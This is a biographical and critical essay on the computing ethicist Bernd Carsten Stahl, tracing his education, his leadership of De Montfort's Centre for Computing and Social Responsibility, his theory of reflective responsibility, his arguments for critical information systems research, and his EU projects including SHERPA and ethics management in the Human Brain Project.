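# Bernd Carsten Stahl: his career and work, from critical information systems research to Nottingham

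## Who is Bernd Carsten Stahl, and what posts has he held?

Bernd Carsten Stahl is an academic who writes about the ethics of computing. Since October 2022 he has worked in the School of Computer Science at the University of Nottingham, where he is Professor of Critical Research in Technology. Before that he spent nearly twenty years at De Montfort University in Leicester, where he directed the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR), which studies the social and ethical effects of computers, from 2010 to 2022.

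Stahl studied engineering, economics and philosophy, and made his career in information systems, a discipline that looks at technology inside organisations. He now writes a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI), which he came to from that background rather than from machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. His background shows in the present interest he gives in his Nottingham profile, the metaphor of an ecosystem for the ethical and social issues of AI, since an ecosystem includes companies, users and regulators as well as software.

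### Engineering, philosophy and a doctorate

Stahl served as an officer in the German army from 1987 to 1997. During those years he earned a Diplom in industrial engineering, a German degree that combines engineering with business, at the University of the German Armed Forces in Hamburg. He finished it in September 1994 with a thesis on automatically adapting robot control programs, which was roughly the closest his formal education came to AI.

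Stahl then studied philosophy. In January 1998 he completed a master's degree in philosophy and economics at the University of Hagen, with a thesis on the ethics of technology assessment that used the engineer's responsibility as its example. In June 2000 he completed a French postgraduate degree in philosophy at the Université Michel de Montaigne in Bordeaux, for which he wrote about the types of responsibility and how responsibility relates to time. His doctorate, from the University of Witten/Herdecke in December 2002, was on responsibility in the business use of information technology. Its German title is Dr. rer. pol., a doctorate in the political and economic sciences, which Stahl translates as a PhD in information systems. He wrote all three theses before he held a permanent post in England, and his theory of "reflective responsibility", which applies the idea of responsibility to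 itself, came out of the last one.

Sources differ slightly on when Stahl was at Witten/Herdecke. His Nottingham profile, which is his own account, lists his doctoral work and a research assistantship there between 1998 and 2003. The European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, lists him there from 1997 to 2000. Neither source gives separate dates for the assistantship and the doctorate, so it is not certain when he left. They could both be roughly right if the assistantship ended in 2000, when he moved to University College Dublin, and he continued his doctorate until he received the degree in December 2002. He was a lecturer in Dublin until 2003, with a joint appointment in the German Department and the Department of Information Systems.

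### Information systems, computer ethics and critical research

Information systems (IS) is the academic study of how organisations and people build, manage and use information technology. When a hospital adopts new records software, a computer scientist might ask whether it is fast and correct, while an IS scholar is more likely to ask why the nurses still keep paper notes. Most IS research is empirical and uses methods from the social sciences.

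In *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT* (information and communication technology), Stahl, Eden and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that ethics was never a mainstream concern in information systems. They identify a 1986 article by Mason as the founding text. Mason reduced the subject to privacy, accuracy, property and access. His article was an opinion piece with two references, neither of them about computer ethics.

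Computer ethics, the study of the moral problems that computing raises, was by then a field of its own. It took shape in the 1980s, though people had worried about these problems since the start of digital computing, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a famous early statement of them. Privacy is the field's largest topic. Others include security, the ownership of software and digital content, unequal access to computers, free speech, and whether programmers form a profession with duties like those of doctors.

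Computer ethics and information systems (IS) research overlap in topics but differ sharply in method. Philosophers lead computer ethics, and they mostly argue from concepts. They have reason to distrust surveys, because facts about what people do or believe do not settle what people ought to do. Stahl and colleagues point out that if a study found that the vast majority of respondents saw nothing wrong with sharing software, it would not follow that sharing software is justified. IS researchers routinely collect data on attitudes and behaviour, and tend to define ethics in only a sentence or two. Stahl was trained in philosophy but based in an IS department, and much of what is distinctive in his career comes from working in both fields.

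The third tradition, critical research, appears in his job title. In information systems, it aims to expose and change unjust or disempowering uses of technology, whereas most research only describes them. It developed from the ideas of Kant, then Marx, and then the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists that included Adorno and, later, Habermas. In *Critical responsible innovation* (2024), Stahl says the core of the approach is its "critical intention", the wish to intervene in social reality and improve it. This improvement is usually called emancipation, which he defines using a phrase from two other information systems scholars, Klein and Huynh: "that more people can achieve their potential to a greater degree".

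That standard is loose, so a researcher who adopts it still has to decide whose potential is at stake and what stands in its way. Much critical research therefore examines obstacles such as surveillance, managerial power, and ideas so familiar that people take them for facts. Critical researchers also generally hold that people make and remake social reality, so an arrangement that looks natural has a history and could have turned out otherwise. Routledge, the publisher of Stahl's book on the subject, describes its question as how information systems can help to overcome oppression, and notes that ethics is central to its theory.

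A socio-technical system consists of technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. A designer who accepts this idea has to plan the work and the workplace along with the machine. Enid Mumford, a British researcher, built a design method on it called ETHICS. In his essay on her, *ETHICS, Morality and Critique*, Stahl argues that her work, critical IS research and computer ethics share the aim of making technology ethically acceptable in its design and use. This is a generous reading, since the three literatures are rather different in style, but it explains how he could regard them as a single project.

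### De Montfort and the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility

Stahl joined De Montfort and CCSR in 2003. The Alpbach forum lists his ranks there as senior lecturer, reader (a British grade just below professor) and professor, but not when he reached each. While he was a reader, a biography published by the Information Resources Management Association (IRMA) described his field as the normative questions that arise from the use of ICT, with an emphasis on responsibility. He was also interested in what IS researchers can claim to know.

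The centre Stahl joined was eight years old and had grown out of teaching. De Montfort started a degree in business information systems in 1990 under Simon Rogerson, a lecturer who had developed software at Thorn Lighting. Rogerson's final-year module included some material on professional conduct, and in October 1994 he added a module on computer ethics. It was the School of Computing Sciences' first module on ethics, according to Short (2021), in *Papers of Simon Rogerson, Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics*. Rogerson launched CCSR in March 1995 at ETHICOMP95, the first in a continuing series of conferences on computer ethics.

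The new centre made its first public offer to businesses. Times Higher Education's *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995) reported that it would help firms check whether they were developing their information systems responsibly, and that Rogerson wanted them to undergo "some sort of ethical audit". The auditor would follow a company's path from its mission statement to its working computer systems, stopping at the "ethical hot spots". One of these, in his view, was the bargaining between users and managers over what a new system should cost and do. The article also listed the centre's research topics, which included privacy, fraud, obscenity, the devaluing of jobs and a possible gulf between people with and without access to information.

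Two months later, Rogerson and Terrell Ward Bynum, who directed a similar centre at Southern Connecticut State University, set out the wider programme in the article *Cyberspace* (1995). They divided the work into three parts. Developers should identify the moral dilemmas of a proposed system and debate them with its clients and users. Society should scrutinise each new technology before anyone applies it, much as drug companies weigh the benefits and harms of a new medicine. Governments above all needed strategies for using the technology fairly, because it was likely to cause unemployment and exclusion. At the conference, Mary Prior, a colleague at De Montfort, had gone further and proposed a Hippocratic oath for computer professionals.

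Rogerson ran the centre for fifteen years and became Europe's first professor of computer ethics in 1998. Stahl succeeded him as director in July 2010. De Montfort University's leaflet for prospective clients, *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility* (2011), offers privacy impact assessments, staff training and early warning of failing or unethical systems, and describes CCSR as the only centre of its kind in the UK. It lists Professor Stahl as the contact, so he held a chair by then.

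The grants had become larger. Rogerson (2022), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives amounts for many of his grants. The largest amount he gives for a grant that began before 2009 is £90,000, which the British government paid for a study of electronic voting in 2001 and 2002. Two projects that started in 2009 each had about €1 million in European Union funding, though those sums probably cover all the partners in each project and not Leicester alone. Even so, they mark a shift from small commissions to European consortia, and almost all of Stahl's directorship came after that shift.

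It is harder to judge how much influence this brought. De Montfort University's *Impact template (REF3a)*, written for the national exercise that grades British university research, calls CCSR a key adviser to the European Commission on computing and ethics. Universities write these documents to earn a high grade, so the phrase may exaggerate CCSR's role. The commissions it also lists are firmer evidence: the voting study, whose sponsors included the Electoral Commission, and guidance to Leicester City Council on a project to integrate its customer data.

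Stahl took two further degrees at De Montfort while he worked there. He received a master's in business law in October 2007, with a dissertation on forensic computing, the recovery of evidence from digital devices. He also received a Doctor of Science, a higher doctorate, under the title "Ethics and Critique in ICT Research and Development". One published account of his career dates it to October 2013 and another to 2015. Stahl lists three posts elsewhere on his website: a visiting professorship in philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands from 2012, the Wilhelm Rieger visiting professorship at Erlangen-Nürnberg, where he gave his first seminar in May 2013, and a fellowship of the research college of the University of Siegen from September 2014. The Erlangen post was attached to a chair of innovation management.

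### Responsible research and innovation

They were heading towards responsible research and innovation (RRI), a policy and research approach whose supporters want innovators to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, engage the public and respond to what they learn. Most writers cite René von Schomberg's 2011 definition of RRI as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that both the process and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

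In practice RRI tries to coordinate existing activities, such as ethics review, impact assessment and public consultation, from the start of a research programme. It differs from computer ethics mainly in its target. A computer ethicist typically analyses a problem, such as the ownership of software, while someone working on RRI tries to change how funders and laboratories decide what to build. That aim is close to the comparison with new medicines that Rogerson and Bynum made in 1995.

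Stahl and his co-authors gave several reasons for this shift. An ethics of computers made sense when a computer was a recognisable object, but once cars and telephones ran on computing too, it became hard to say where such an ethics stopped. Older ethical tools were also becoming less useful. Informed consent, which medical researchers rely on, is difficult to apply to some new uses of computing, and the traditional idea of responsibility assumes that one person performs one clearly bounded act, which seldom happens in networked systems.

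RRI was also attractive because it came with funding. The European Commission made it a theme across Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of more than €70 billion. Only €462 million was reserved for work directly on RRI and related topics, but that was a great deal for a field used to grants in the tens of thousands. Stahl and colleagues expected some researchers to resist RRI as a threat to academic freedom, and thought it by no means certain that the approach would work.

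A deeper difficulty is reconciling RRI with the critical tradition. RRI normally operates inside a research system that serves markets, and a thoroughgoing critical theorist may reject that system altogether. Stahl, who had by then spent a decade in large publicly funded projects, raised this conflict himself in 2024. He treated it as a matter of degree, because a researcher can accept more or less of the status quo and lean more towards describing or towards intervening. A strict Marxist would probably call that position a compromise.

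The centre's projects reflected Stahl's research interests as its director. De Montfort University's *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility projects*, from the later part of his tenure, lists eight research projects. Five have RRI in their descriptions, including the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme in neuroscience and computing, and ORBIT, an observatory for RRI in ICT. Two more deal with AI, including SHERPA, which Stahl coordinated.

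### Nottingham

Stahl gave up the directorship in September 2022 and started at Nottingham the next month, though he remained a member of CCSR until 2023. He kept the title Professor of Critical Research in Technology, which he already held in Leicester according to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. At Nottingham he leads a research group, Responsible Digital Futures, and teaches a module on professional ethics in computing with his colleague Elvira Perez Vallejos.

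He has since returned to Leicester, where he was billed to give a talk in May 2025 on whether future airspace, with drones in it, can be safe, trustworthy and fair. By that year, De Montfort University was also using the initials CCSR for a research cluster in Creativity, Media and Social Responsibility. The university credits the cluster with more than thirty years of work on the ethics of digital technology.

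## What did he argue as a critical information systems researcher?

Stahl published *Responsible Management of Information Systems* in 2004, the year after he moved to De Montfort. Like his doctorate, the book is about who should answer for what when a business uses information technology. In the chapter *Why Responsibility and Information Systems?*, Stahl (2004) says he built on responsibility because the idea developed alongside modern technology, it resembles both business and IT in its structure, and writers in many fields had already developed ethical theories of it.

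### Applying responsibility to itself

*Accountability and Reflective Responsibility in Information Systems*, a later conference paper that summarises Stahl's theory, defines responsibility as the ascription of an object to a subject. The subject is whoever is responsible, usually a person, and the object is what they are responsible for. On this view, people create responsibility when they hold someone answerable, rather than discovering it as a fact. They normally do so to improve their life together, and they back it with rewards or punishments. They therefore also need rules that everyone involved accepts and an authority to apply them. A court has the law and a judge, but moral responsibility has no obvious equivalent of either.

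Computing makes it harder to ascribe responsibility. Stahl's running example is a multinational company that installs enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which gives managers live data from across the firm. Philosophers usually hold people responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause and had the freedom, knowledge and power to change. The chief executive has the power to introduce the system but cannot judge its effects in detail. The staff who enter the data understand their own part of the system but lack an overview and can change very little. It is just as hard to say what people are responsible for. Some harms build up from individually innocent acts, such as driving a car, and others are side effects, such as redundancies after a reorganisation. If people also answer for what they fail to do, each of them is responsible for an infinite number of things.

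Stahl's remedy is "reflective responsibility", which means asking whether an ascription of responsibility is itself responsible. In *Reflective Responsibility*, the chapter that introduces the idea, Stahl (2004) compares this with an old refutation of scepticism, which holds that if there is no truth, the sceptic's claim that there is no truth cannot be true. The comparison is only partly apt, because applying responsibility to itself produces a test that some ascriptions pass and others fail, rather than a refutation.

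He constructs the test by first looking for what most ascriptions have in common, and he finds three features:

- **Openness.** Nobody can fully predict the outcome or shut out interested parties. Even in a courtroom, outsiders may appear as witnesses or experts.
- **Affinity to action.** People who hold someone responsible expect something to change.
- **Teleology**, or direction towards a goal. People judge by consequences, and they assume some idea of a good life.

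He then turns each feature into a question about a given ascription. Is it open to the people it affects? Will it change anything? Does it rest on a defensible idea of the good life and take account of the relevant consequences? Because people make these ascriptions together and all have equal dignity, Stahl concludes that everyone affected should have a say. In practice, this resembles what Habermas called a discourse, a discussion among equals in which the better argument is supposed to win.

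Stahl's argument is weak where he moves from what most ascriptions of responsibility are like to what all of them should be like. He lists revenge among the possible motives for holding someone responsible, and a survey of common features cannot show that a vengeful ascription is a bad one. His premise about equal dignity would support that conclusion, but it does not come from the survey, and the 2004 chapter was meant to clarify responsibility without using any other theory. His claim that ascriptions depend on consequences rather than intentions is also doubtful, since criminal law separates murder from manslaughter largely by intention.

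### What the test does for privacy

Shopkeepers have always noted down what their customers like. When a company connects its ERP system to software for managing customer relations, the same practice produces large files on individuals. No clerk does anything wrong by entering a single preference, so no one person is to blame for the files.

Under Stahl's approach, a manager with enough power starts by identifying the people affected, including the customers. Together they decide who will answer for privacy, and under what rules. One candidate is the group implementing the system. Because the group is a collective, the ethics and law of privacy are unclear, and the customers are outside the company, this is harder to arrange than making the chief information officer responsible for the project's cost, which mainly requires giving her the right figures in time to act on them. The group would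 need surveys, focus groups or something similar to learn what customers want and are entitled to, and would then have to change the system accordingly. Stahl calls such arrangements accountability, meaning the mechanisms that connect a subject (here, the group) to an object (privacy), without which naming a responsible party achieves nothing.

This improves on looking for a culprit afterwards, because the discussion can happen before the files exist. But it covers only the harms that somebody thinks of. Stahl says unintended effects can enter the discussion if at least one participant raises them. The approach also relies on a manager to start a process that may limit what managers can do.

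Stahl was aware that power could undermine the scheme. He describes "pathologies" of accountability, in which the mechanism no longer serves its original purpose. An employer may justify monitoring staff as a way to check that they are keeping to their contracts, but in practice it is often a one-sided use of power that companies seldom discuss with them. Here his work on responsibility leads into critical research, which studies power directly.

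### Is critical research ethical by nature?

Information systems scholars commonly sort research into three kinds. Positivists treat reality as independent of the observer and look for general laws. Interpretive researchers try to understand what people mean by their actions. Critical research is the third kind, but Stahl (2008), in *The ethical nature of critical research in information systems* (*Information Systems Journal*), classifies it by its critical intention to change society and promote emancipation. This intention comes with critical topics, such as power at work or unequal access to computers, and critical theories, including those of Marx, Habermas and Foucault. There are also critical methodologies, which tend to pay close attention to language.

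He then argues that this kind of research is ethical in nature, using two traditions of moral philosophy that he calls German and French. In the German tradition, as Stahl (2008) explains in *Researching Ethics and Morality in Information Systems*, morality is the set of rules that a group in fact accepts, and ethics is the reflection that justifies them. For example, if a company's staff all think it acceptable for managers to read their email, that belief is part of their morality, and examining whether they have good reason for it is ethics.

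The French tradition probably owes most to the philosopher Paul Ricœur, the subject of an earlier conference paper. In *A Critical View of the Ethical Nature of Interpretive Research*, Stahl (2005) explains that Ricœur uses "ethics" for the desire for a good life and "morality" for the duties people need because a shared idea of the good life will not by itself prevent violence. Ricœur adds prudence, the practical wisdom to apply those duties to particular cases.

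A critical researcher wants to change an arrangement because it is unjust. Facts alone do not settle what anyone ought to do, so she also needs a premise about what is good or right. She is therefore doing ethics in the German sense, because she is questioning an accepted morality, and in the French sense, because she has an idea of the good life and wants others to be able to live it.

This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on defining critical research as an attempt to make society better, which already makes it ethical. Not everyone in the field would accept that definition. McGrath, in *Doing critical research in information systems* (2005), discusses a widely praised critical book by Chrisanthi Avgerou, who denies that emancipation is desirable everywhere.

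The conclusion also doesn't distinguish critical research from other kinds. Stahl argued in 2005 that interpretive research is intrinsically ethical too, because nobody can understand another person without taking them seriously as a human being with rights. In 2008 he found ethical foundations even in positivism, whose founder Auguste Comte hoped that science would end poverty, illiteracy and disease. That last argument is weak, since Comte's hopes don't make a modern survey of software users a work of ethics. Critical researchers, as Stahl defines them, still differ from positivists in needing a moral premise to state their research questions.

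"Ethical" here means concerned with ethics, not morally good, so a researcher with a foolish idea of emancipation would still qualify. The argument does establish that critical researchers owe their readers a moral justification, though Stahl acknowledged that they had not agreed on one.

### The family doctors' claims system

Stahl and Brooke (2008) wrote *The contribution of critical IS research* to interest working IT professionals in critical research. Carole Brooke was at the University of Lincoln, and the article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for the computing profession. They open with a case from the published literature. A central department introduces a system for family doctors to submit their claims electronically and promises to reduce their paperwork, but hardly consults them. Most of the benefits go to the central IT department and very few to the doctors,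 while the outside suppliers follow the department's specification and look after their own interests. The doctors become disillusioned and start to resist. The system never delivers what its sponsors promised, but it stays because the central purchasing authority has the power to keep it.

A study of efficiency would probably measure the cost of processing a claim, the error rate and the number of doctors using the system. If it counted only the central department's costs, it might report a success. If it recorded the low uptake, it would tend to treat the doctors' resistance as an obstacle and recommend training or a better interface.

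A critical researcher would ask who wrote the requirements and whose paperwork the system reduced. They would treat the doctors' resistance as evidence, because the doctors may have been right that they were doing extra work for someone else's benefit. Above all, they would try to explain why a failed system survived. The authority's control over purchasing can explain that, but efficiency cannot.

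Stahl and Brooke list poor communication and a lack of user involvement among the usual factors in failure. But consultation would have changed little here if the doctors had no power to refuse the system, and the usual textbook advice to consult users does not address that. Stahl and Brooke also warn practitioners against trivialising the critical approach or getting lost in its complexities, and the second is a real risk for anyone who turns from working on a claims system to reading Habermas.

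### Emancipation in other cultures

A European academic who sets out to emancipate people in a poorer country may be imposing European values on them. Stahl (2006) takes this objection seriously in *Emancipation in cross-cultural IS research*, an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. He points to the former Warsaw Pact states, which drew on the same Marxist critique of capitalism that still informs critical research and arguably did not emancipate anyone. He also discusses the dispute in France and Germany over Muslim women's headscarves, which opponents see as a sign of subjugation and defenders see as a free expression of belief that also lets women mix more easily with men.

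Asking people whether they feel emancipated does not settle such cases. Stahl observes that if emancipation is only a feeling of having achieved one's potential, then a contented slave would count as free, and someone could emancipate people by lowering their sense of their potential.

He answers the charge of imperialism with two arguments. First, researchers affect other cultures whatever they do, because even choosing to stay away helps to preserve existing arrangements. Second, a researcher can promote a procedure without dictating its result. For example, some software for group decisions lets participants comment anonymously. Western researchers often describe this as liberating, but it may conflict with a culture of "saving face". He therefore argues that the researcher should not prescribe anonymity. She should help the people concerned to work out what emancipation means for them,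 even if she dislikes their conclusions, and insist only on the conditions that make this possible, such as freedom of speech, democratic participation and the inclusion of everyone with a stake.

This answers the crudest form of the objection, but those conditions are not neutral between cultures either. A person anxious to save face would avoid a discussion in which anyone may openly challenge anyone else. In the headscarf case, the researcher would have to judge whether the women were speaking without pressure, which is close to the original dispute. Stahl accepts some of this, since he says critical researchers have biases and should reflect on them. But he goes too far when he claims that the only alternative to emancipatory research is complete relativism. Someone can believe slavery is wrong everywhere and still doubt that visiting information systems researchers should try to change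 how villagers live.

### Theory and practice

McGrath objected that critical researchers in information systems had put much effort into defining critical research, less into doing it, and almost none into reflecting on their methods. When they reported fieldwork, they described their methods much as other researchers did. Readers could not tell how the researchers had got from interviews to a critique, or how the work had changed the people involved. McGrath thought this drove doctoral students away, because they could find better guidance on other approaches.

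McGrath also gave an example of a researcher whose commitment to a cause led her to find what she was looking for. In a feminist study, the researcher had argued that word processors of the late 1970s and early 1980s reflected a biased image of female secretaries, because they forced users through rigid layers of menus. McGrath pointed out that banking and insurance software of the period, used mostly by male managers, had the same menus.

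McGrath does not discuss Stahl, but the complaint fits much of Stahl's work from these years. His ERP company is hypothetical, the claims system comes from someone else's research, and his 2008 journal article relies on three existing studies. He has a partial defence, since fieldwork alone cannot answer moral questions and somebody has to work on the concepts. But when he cites McGrath in 2006, Stahl concedes that critical researchers have no agreed method for promoting emancipation, and adds that this is to some degree unproblematic because they reflect on their own assumptions anyway. That is a poor answer to McGrath, who asked for reflection on fieldwork in particular and found very little.

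Myers and Klein (2011), in *A Set of Principles for Conducting Critical Research in Information Systems*, tried to fill the gap by proposing the kind of guidance that positivist and interpretive researchers already had. This did not lead to a large increase in critical research. Michel, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Critical Perspectives*, cite a count of 86 articles using critical theory in eight leading journals between 1991 and 2021, with fewer after 2010 than in the decade before.

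### The essay on Enid Mumford

Mumford had the practical experience that McGrath found lacking. She and her colleagues tested their socio-technical ideas by using them to design systems in real workplaces. In his 2007 essay on her, Stahl rereads her work from the standpoint of critical research and computer ethics, hoping to strengthen her argument. He also asks what the three approaches can learn from one another.

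Critical researchers could learn from Mumford how to intervene, because her ETHICS method gave designers practical steps to follow, which a theory of emancipation does not. In return, they could offer her a better account of power. McGrath's short history of the field suggests why she needed one. In the 1970s, Mumford wanted to improve working life within existing industrial society, and she relied on trade unions to represent the workers. When global competition grew harsher and the unions lost influence, companies increasingly abandoned socio-technical design.

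Mumford wanted systems that were humanly acceptable, but workers may accept a system because they are used to it or afraid to object. Computer ethics could help here, because Stahl distinguishes between the rules people accept and the reasons that would justify them. Computer ethicists could in turn test their principles against the compromises of an actual project. Mumford's method would have involved the family doctors in designing the claims system from the start, if the purchasing authority had agreed.

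## What did he do in European projects, and which journals has he edited?

From 2009 Stahl did much of his work in European research projects, which gave him the surveys, interviews and company trials that his theoretical writing had lacked. He coordinated four of these projects between 2009 and 2021. From 2013 to 2023 he also worked in the Human Brain Project, a far larger project led by others, where he became ethics director.

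### From computer ethics to responsible innovation

Stahl explained this turn in the 2014 paper he wrote with Grace Eden, Marina Jirotka and Mark Coeckelbergh. It was difficult to say what still counted as a computer. Computing was also merging with biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, which made a separate ethics of computers harder to sustain. The four also worried about relevance. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn had complained about twenty years earlier that the field was of little practical use. Stahl and his colleagues declined to say whether he was right, but they thought computer ethicists should have more influence on public policy and that the field's mainstream had not tried very hard to get it.

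Under responsible research and innovation (RRI), researchers were to ask larger questions. An information systems researcher might study whether employees obey a company's rules on copying software. While scientists were still choosing their projects, someone working on RRI would ask whether the research could help with a "grand challenge" such as an ageing population, and would involve the public in answering.

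Stahl and his co-authors called RRI a "meta-responsibility" for coordinating the responsibilities that people already have. A laboratory, an ethics committee and a funder each have duties, and somebody has to make sure that these fit together and lead to something society can accept. The idea is close to Stahl's reflective responsibility, since both apply responsibility to itself. Unlike reflective responsibility, meta-responsibility is a job that an organisation can give to somebody, and the Human Brain Project gave it to Stahl's team.

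The paper is more convincing about the limits of computer ethics than about RRI as the solution. A funder's interest in informed consent does not make it easier to obtain, and in 2014 there was little evidence that public engagement changed what laboratories built. Stahl also had a stake in the answer, since the paper drew on one EU project he had coordinated and on preparations for another.

### The four projects he coordinated

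An EU project usually has a consortium of universities, companies and other partners, one of which coordinates the rest. De Montfort University was the formal coordinator of all four projects. ETICA's *De Montfort University* page describes Stahl as the "scientific representative of the coordinator", or coordinator for short. He was not yet director of CCSR when ETICA began.

ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) ran from April 2009 to May 2011, according to its website. It had 12 partners and was worth €1 million, according to *Identifying downside of social networking* in the trade magazine New Electronics. The partners wanted to find the ethical problems of new technologies before the technologies came into wide use. They looked 10 to 15 years ahead, reasoning that anything common by then was probably already in a laboratory. They compared publications from governments and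 funders with those from research institutes, and settled on 11 technologies, including artificial intelligence, robotics, cloud computing and quantum computing. They then collected the ethical issues that other writers had raised about each one, and evaluated them from the standpoints of law, gender, institutional ethics and technology assessment.

The list has aged fairly well. But researchers who summarise published opinion will only find problems that somebody has already written about. The partners knew this, and they say in ETICA's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, that they may have overlooked the most important technologies. They defended the work as material for public debate, which is fair, though by that standard the project could hardly fail. In March 2011 they presented their recommendations at the European Parliament,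 asking for ethical impact assessments modelled on environmental ones, a forum for everyone with an interest, and a public "ICT Ethics Observatory" to collect methods and give early warning of problems.

**CONSIDER** studied charities, patient groups and other civil society organisations that take part in research. Its final report, *Civil Society Organisations in Designing Research Governance* (2015), names Stahl as coordinator. A copy of the Commission's data, *CONSIDER*, dates the project from February 2012 to January 2015 and puts the EU's contribution at just under €1.5 million. It was the most empirical of the four projects. The team contacted almost every project in the EU's research programme at the time and found that about one in four worked with at least one such organisation. They then carried out 33 case studies and 107 interviews.

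The team used the cases to build a model that classified projects along two dimensions. A civil society organisation could be distant from the other partners, on equal terms with them, or in charge, and it could either carry out one defined task or help to shape the research. This gives six types of project, and the team wrote guidelines for each. Conflict was most likely when a project had a single civil society partner with low status that joined near the end. The team concluded that civil society partners improve some research but are not worth including in every project.

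CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for CONSIDER reports that the paperwork of an EU project favours professional organisations with educated staff, many of which represent fairly narrow interests such as farming or fishing. Small groups seldom have anyone to do the administration, and movements that oppose the authorities fit in worst. This finding is awkward for Stahl's earlier argument that everyone affected by a technology should have a say in it.

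**Responsible-Industry** ran from 2014 to 2017 with about €1.5 million from the EU. *Responsible Industry*, a page by ITAS, a German institute that took part, lists De Montfort as coordinator, and CORDIS's *Keeping industry responsible* describes the project as Stahl's. He and his partners set out to write a single plan for RRI in companies that make digital technology for health and old age, such as robots for assisted living. They interviewed 30 industry experts, held 15 focus groups and ran a workshop for more than 150 people. They then dropped the single plan because companies differed too much, and wrote a looser framework from which each company could develop its own strategy.

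Four companies, two in Spain and two in Finland, tried the framework. Stahl reported that it helped them see where they could improve, and that in several cases they made changes. The sample was small, and these volunteers were probably more sympathetic than most companies. The obstacles he described are more informative. Responsible innovation costs money that a company has to justify to its owners, and openness about research can conflict with its patents. Stahl concluded that RRI would not spread through industry "by itself" and needed industry standards, softer incentives and public money. In 2014 he and his co-authors had expected resistance from academics defending their freedom, but in industry it came from the profit motive, as critical theorists would have predicted.

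**SHERPA** (2018 to 2021) was the largest of the four and the most directly about artificial intelligence. De Montfort University's *DMU to lead Europe-wide computer ethics project* puts the EU's funding at €2.8 million and names Stahl as coordinator. The 11 partners included a security company, a standards body and an artist. They studied how "smart information systems", their term for AI combined with the analysis of very large data sets, affect ethics and human rights. They planned ten case studies of existing systems and five scenarios of future ones. They would then put possible remedies to the people concerned through interviews, a large online survey and a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see one another's replies between rounds. CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* lists the project's main products as final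 recommendations, a workbook for developers and terms of reference for a possible regulator.

Most of this money went to the partners. De Montfort received €250,062 from CONSIDER, about a sixth of the EU's contribution. Its share of SHERPA was €415,625, according to CORDIS, slightly less than a London research company received. The coordinator mainly gained influence over the questions the projects studied.

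### Ethics in the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) had a budget of about €450 million, more than 150 times that of SHERPA. It brought together over 100 organisations in neuroscience, medicine and computing to build shared tools for studying the brain. It left behind EBRAINS, a research infrastructure that gives scientists brain data, simulation software and access to supercomputers. The project was controversial almost from the start. In July 2014, nine months after the launch, several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission to change the project's management and scientific focus.

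Stahl led ethics work in the Human Brain Project (HBP) but never coordinated the project itself. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers first led its Ethics and Society division. Within that division, the sociologist Nikolas Rose led a Foresight Lab, Lars Klüver led public engagement, and Stahl led "ethics management" (Bitsch, 2023, *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*). When the project reorganised in April 2020, Stahl took charge of two tasks, one on responsible research and innovation (RRI) and one on ethics coordination, in a group led by Lise Bitsch and Arleen Salles. He was ethics director by March 2021, when he gave the talk *RRI in the HBP*, and still held the post in October 2022. The ethics director represented this work in the governance of the whole project.

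In *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, Rainey, Stahl and colleagues describe how the system worked in the early years. When scientists asked who was responsible for ethics, the managers answered "You are!" Every researcher remained responsible for their own work, and the managers took on the meta-responsibility of keeping track of what everyone else had to do and helping them do it.

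The managers started with a questionnaire for every task in the project. The questions ranged from routine matters, such as whether the task involved animals, to remote ones, such as machine consciousness. If a laboratory reported experiments on mice, for example, the managers asked for its official approvals and filed them in a registry on encrypted servers, along with the name of the person in charge and the status of each approval. The laboratory's lead scientist still answered to the local ethics authority.

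Matters without settled rules needed more work. The managers placed each one on an "ethics map", which plotted how likely the issue was against its likely effect on society. Animal experiments generally came out as unlikely to cause a new problem, because scientists were used to the regulations, while unregulated activities tended to score high on both axes. For an issue that no existing procedure covered, the managers drafted an action plan listing the tasks affected, the open questions, the next steps and a review schedule, then went through it with the scientists concerned.

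Each subproject had an ethics rapporteur, usually one of its own researchers, who watched for problems and reported them to the managers and to an advisory board of independent experts. The public could submit questions about any aspect of the project through a website. One working group dealt with data, and another with "dual use", meaning research that might also serve military, security or intelligence purposes.

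Nobody in this system had the final say on ethics. Stahl said in CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical direction of the HBP for the public interest* that in most cases "there is no final ethical arbiter", and he recommended open discussion leading to consensus. This approach puts his early theory of responsibility into practice and shares one of its weaknesses, which is that research normally continues while people are still looking for consensus.

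### What the ethics team reported, and what critics said

Rainey and colleagues were pleased with the early results, writing that researchers had largely stopped seeing ethics as a box-ticking exercise and seemed happy to discuss it, though they gave no figures. A more concrete result was a data protection group, created at the ethics manager's prompting before the project opened its online platforms in March 2016, which led to the terms and conditions for a central part of the system. Rainey and colleagues also admitted that their method took a lot of work, and that rapporteurs were hard to keep because people changed jobs.

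Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021), in *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*, were more guarded after eight years. They had consulted more than 3,300 citizens in three rounds across Europe and used their views in the ethics team's published formal opinions. But they found it hard to trace a citizen's recommendation through the project's many working groups and show that it had changed anything.

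They also found that compliance with the law tended to take attention and resources away from everything else. When the EU's data protection regulation came into force, the project paid attention and found resources for a data protection officer, but it was harder to convey urgency about a speculative question such as artificial consciousness. This matters because supporters of RRI had promised to go beyond compliance. Stahl included this finding among six lessons in his October 2022 talk, *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*. Another was that the success of RRI is "difficult to prove".

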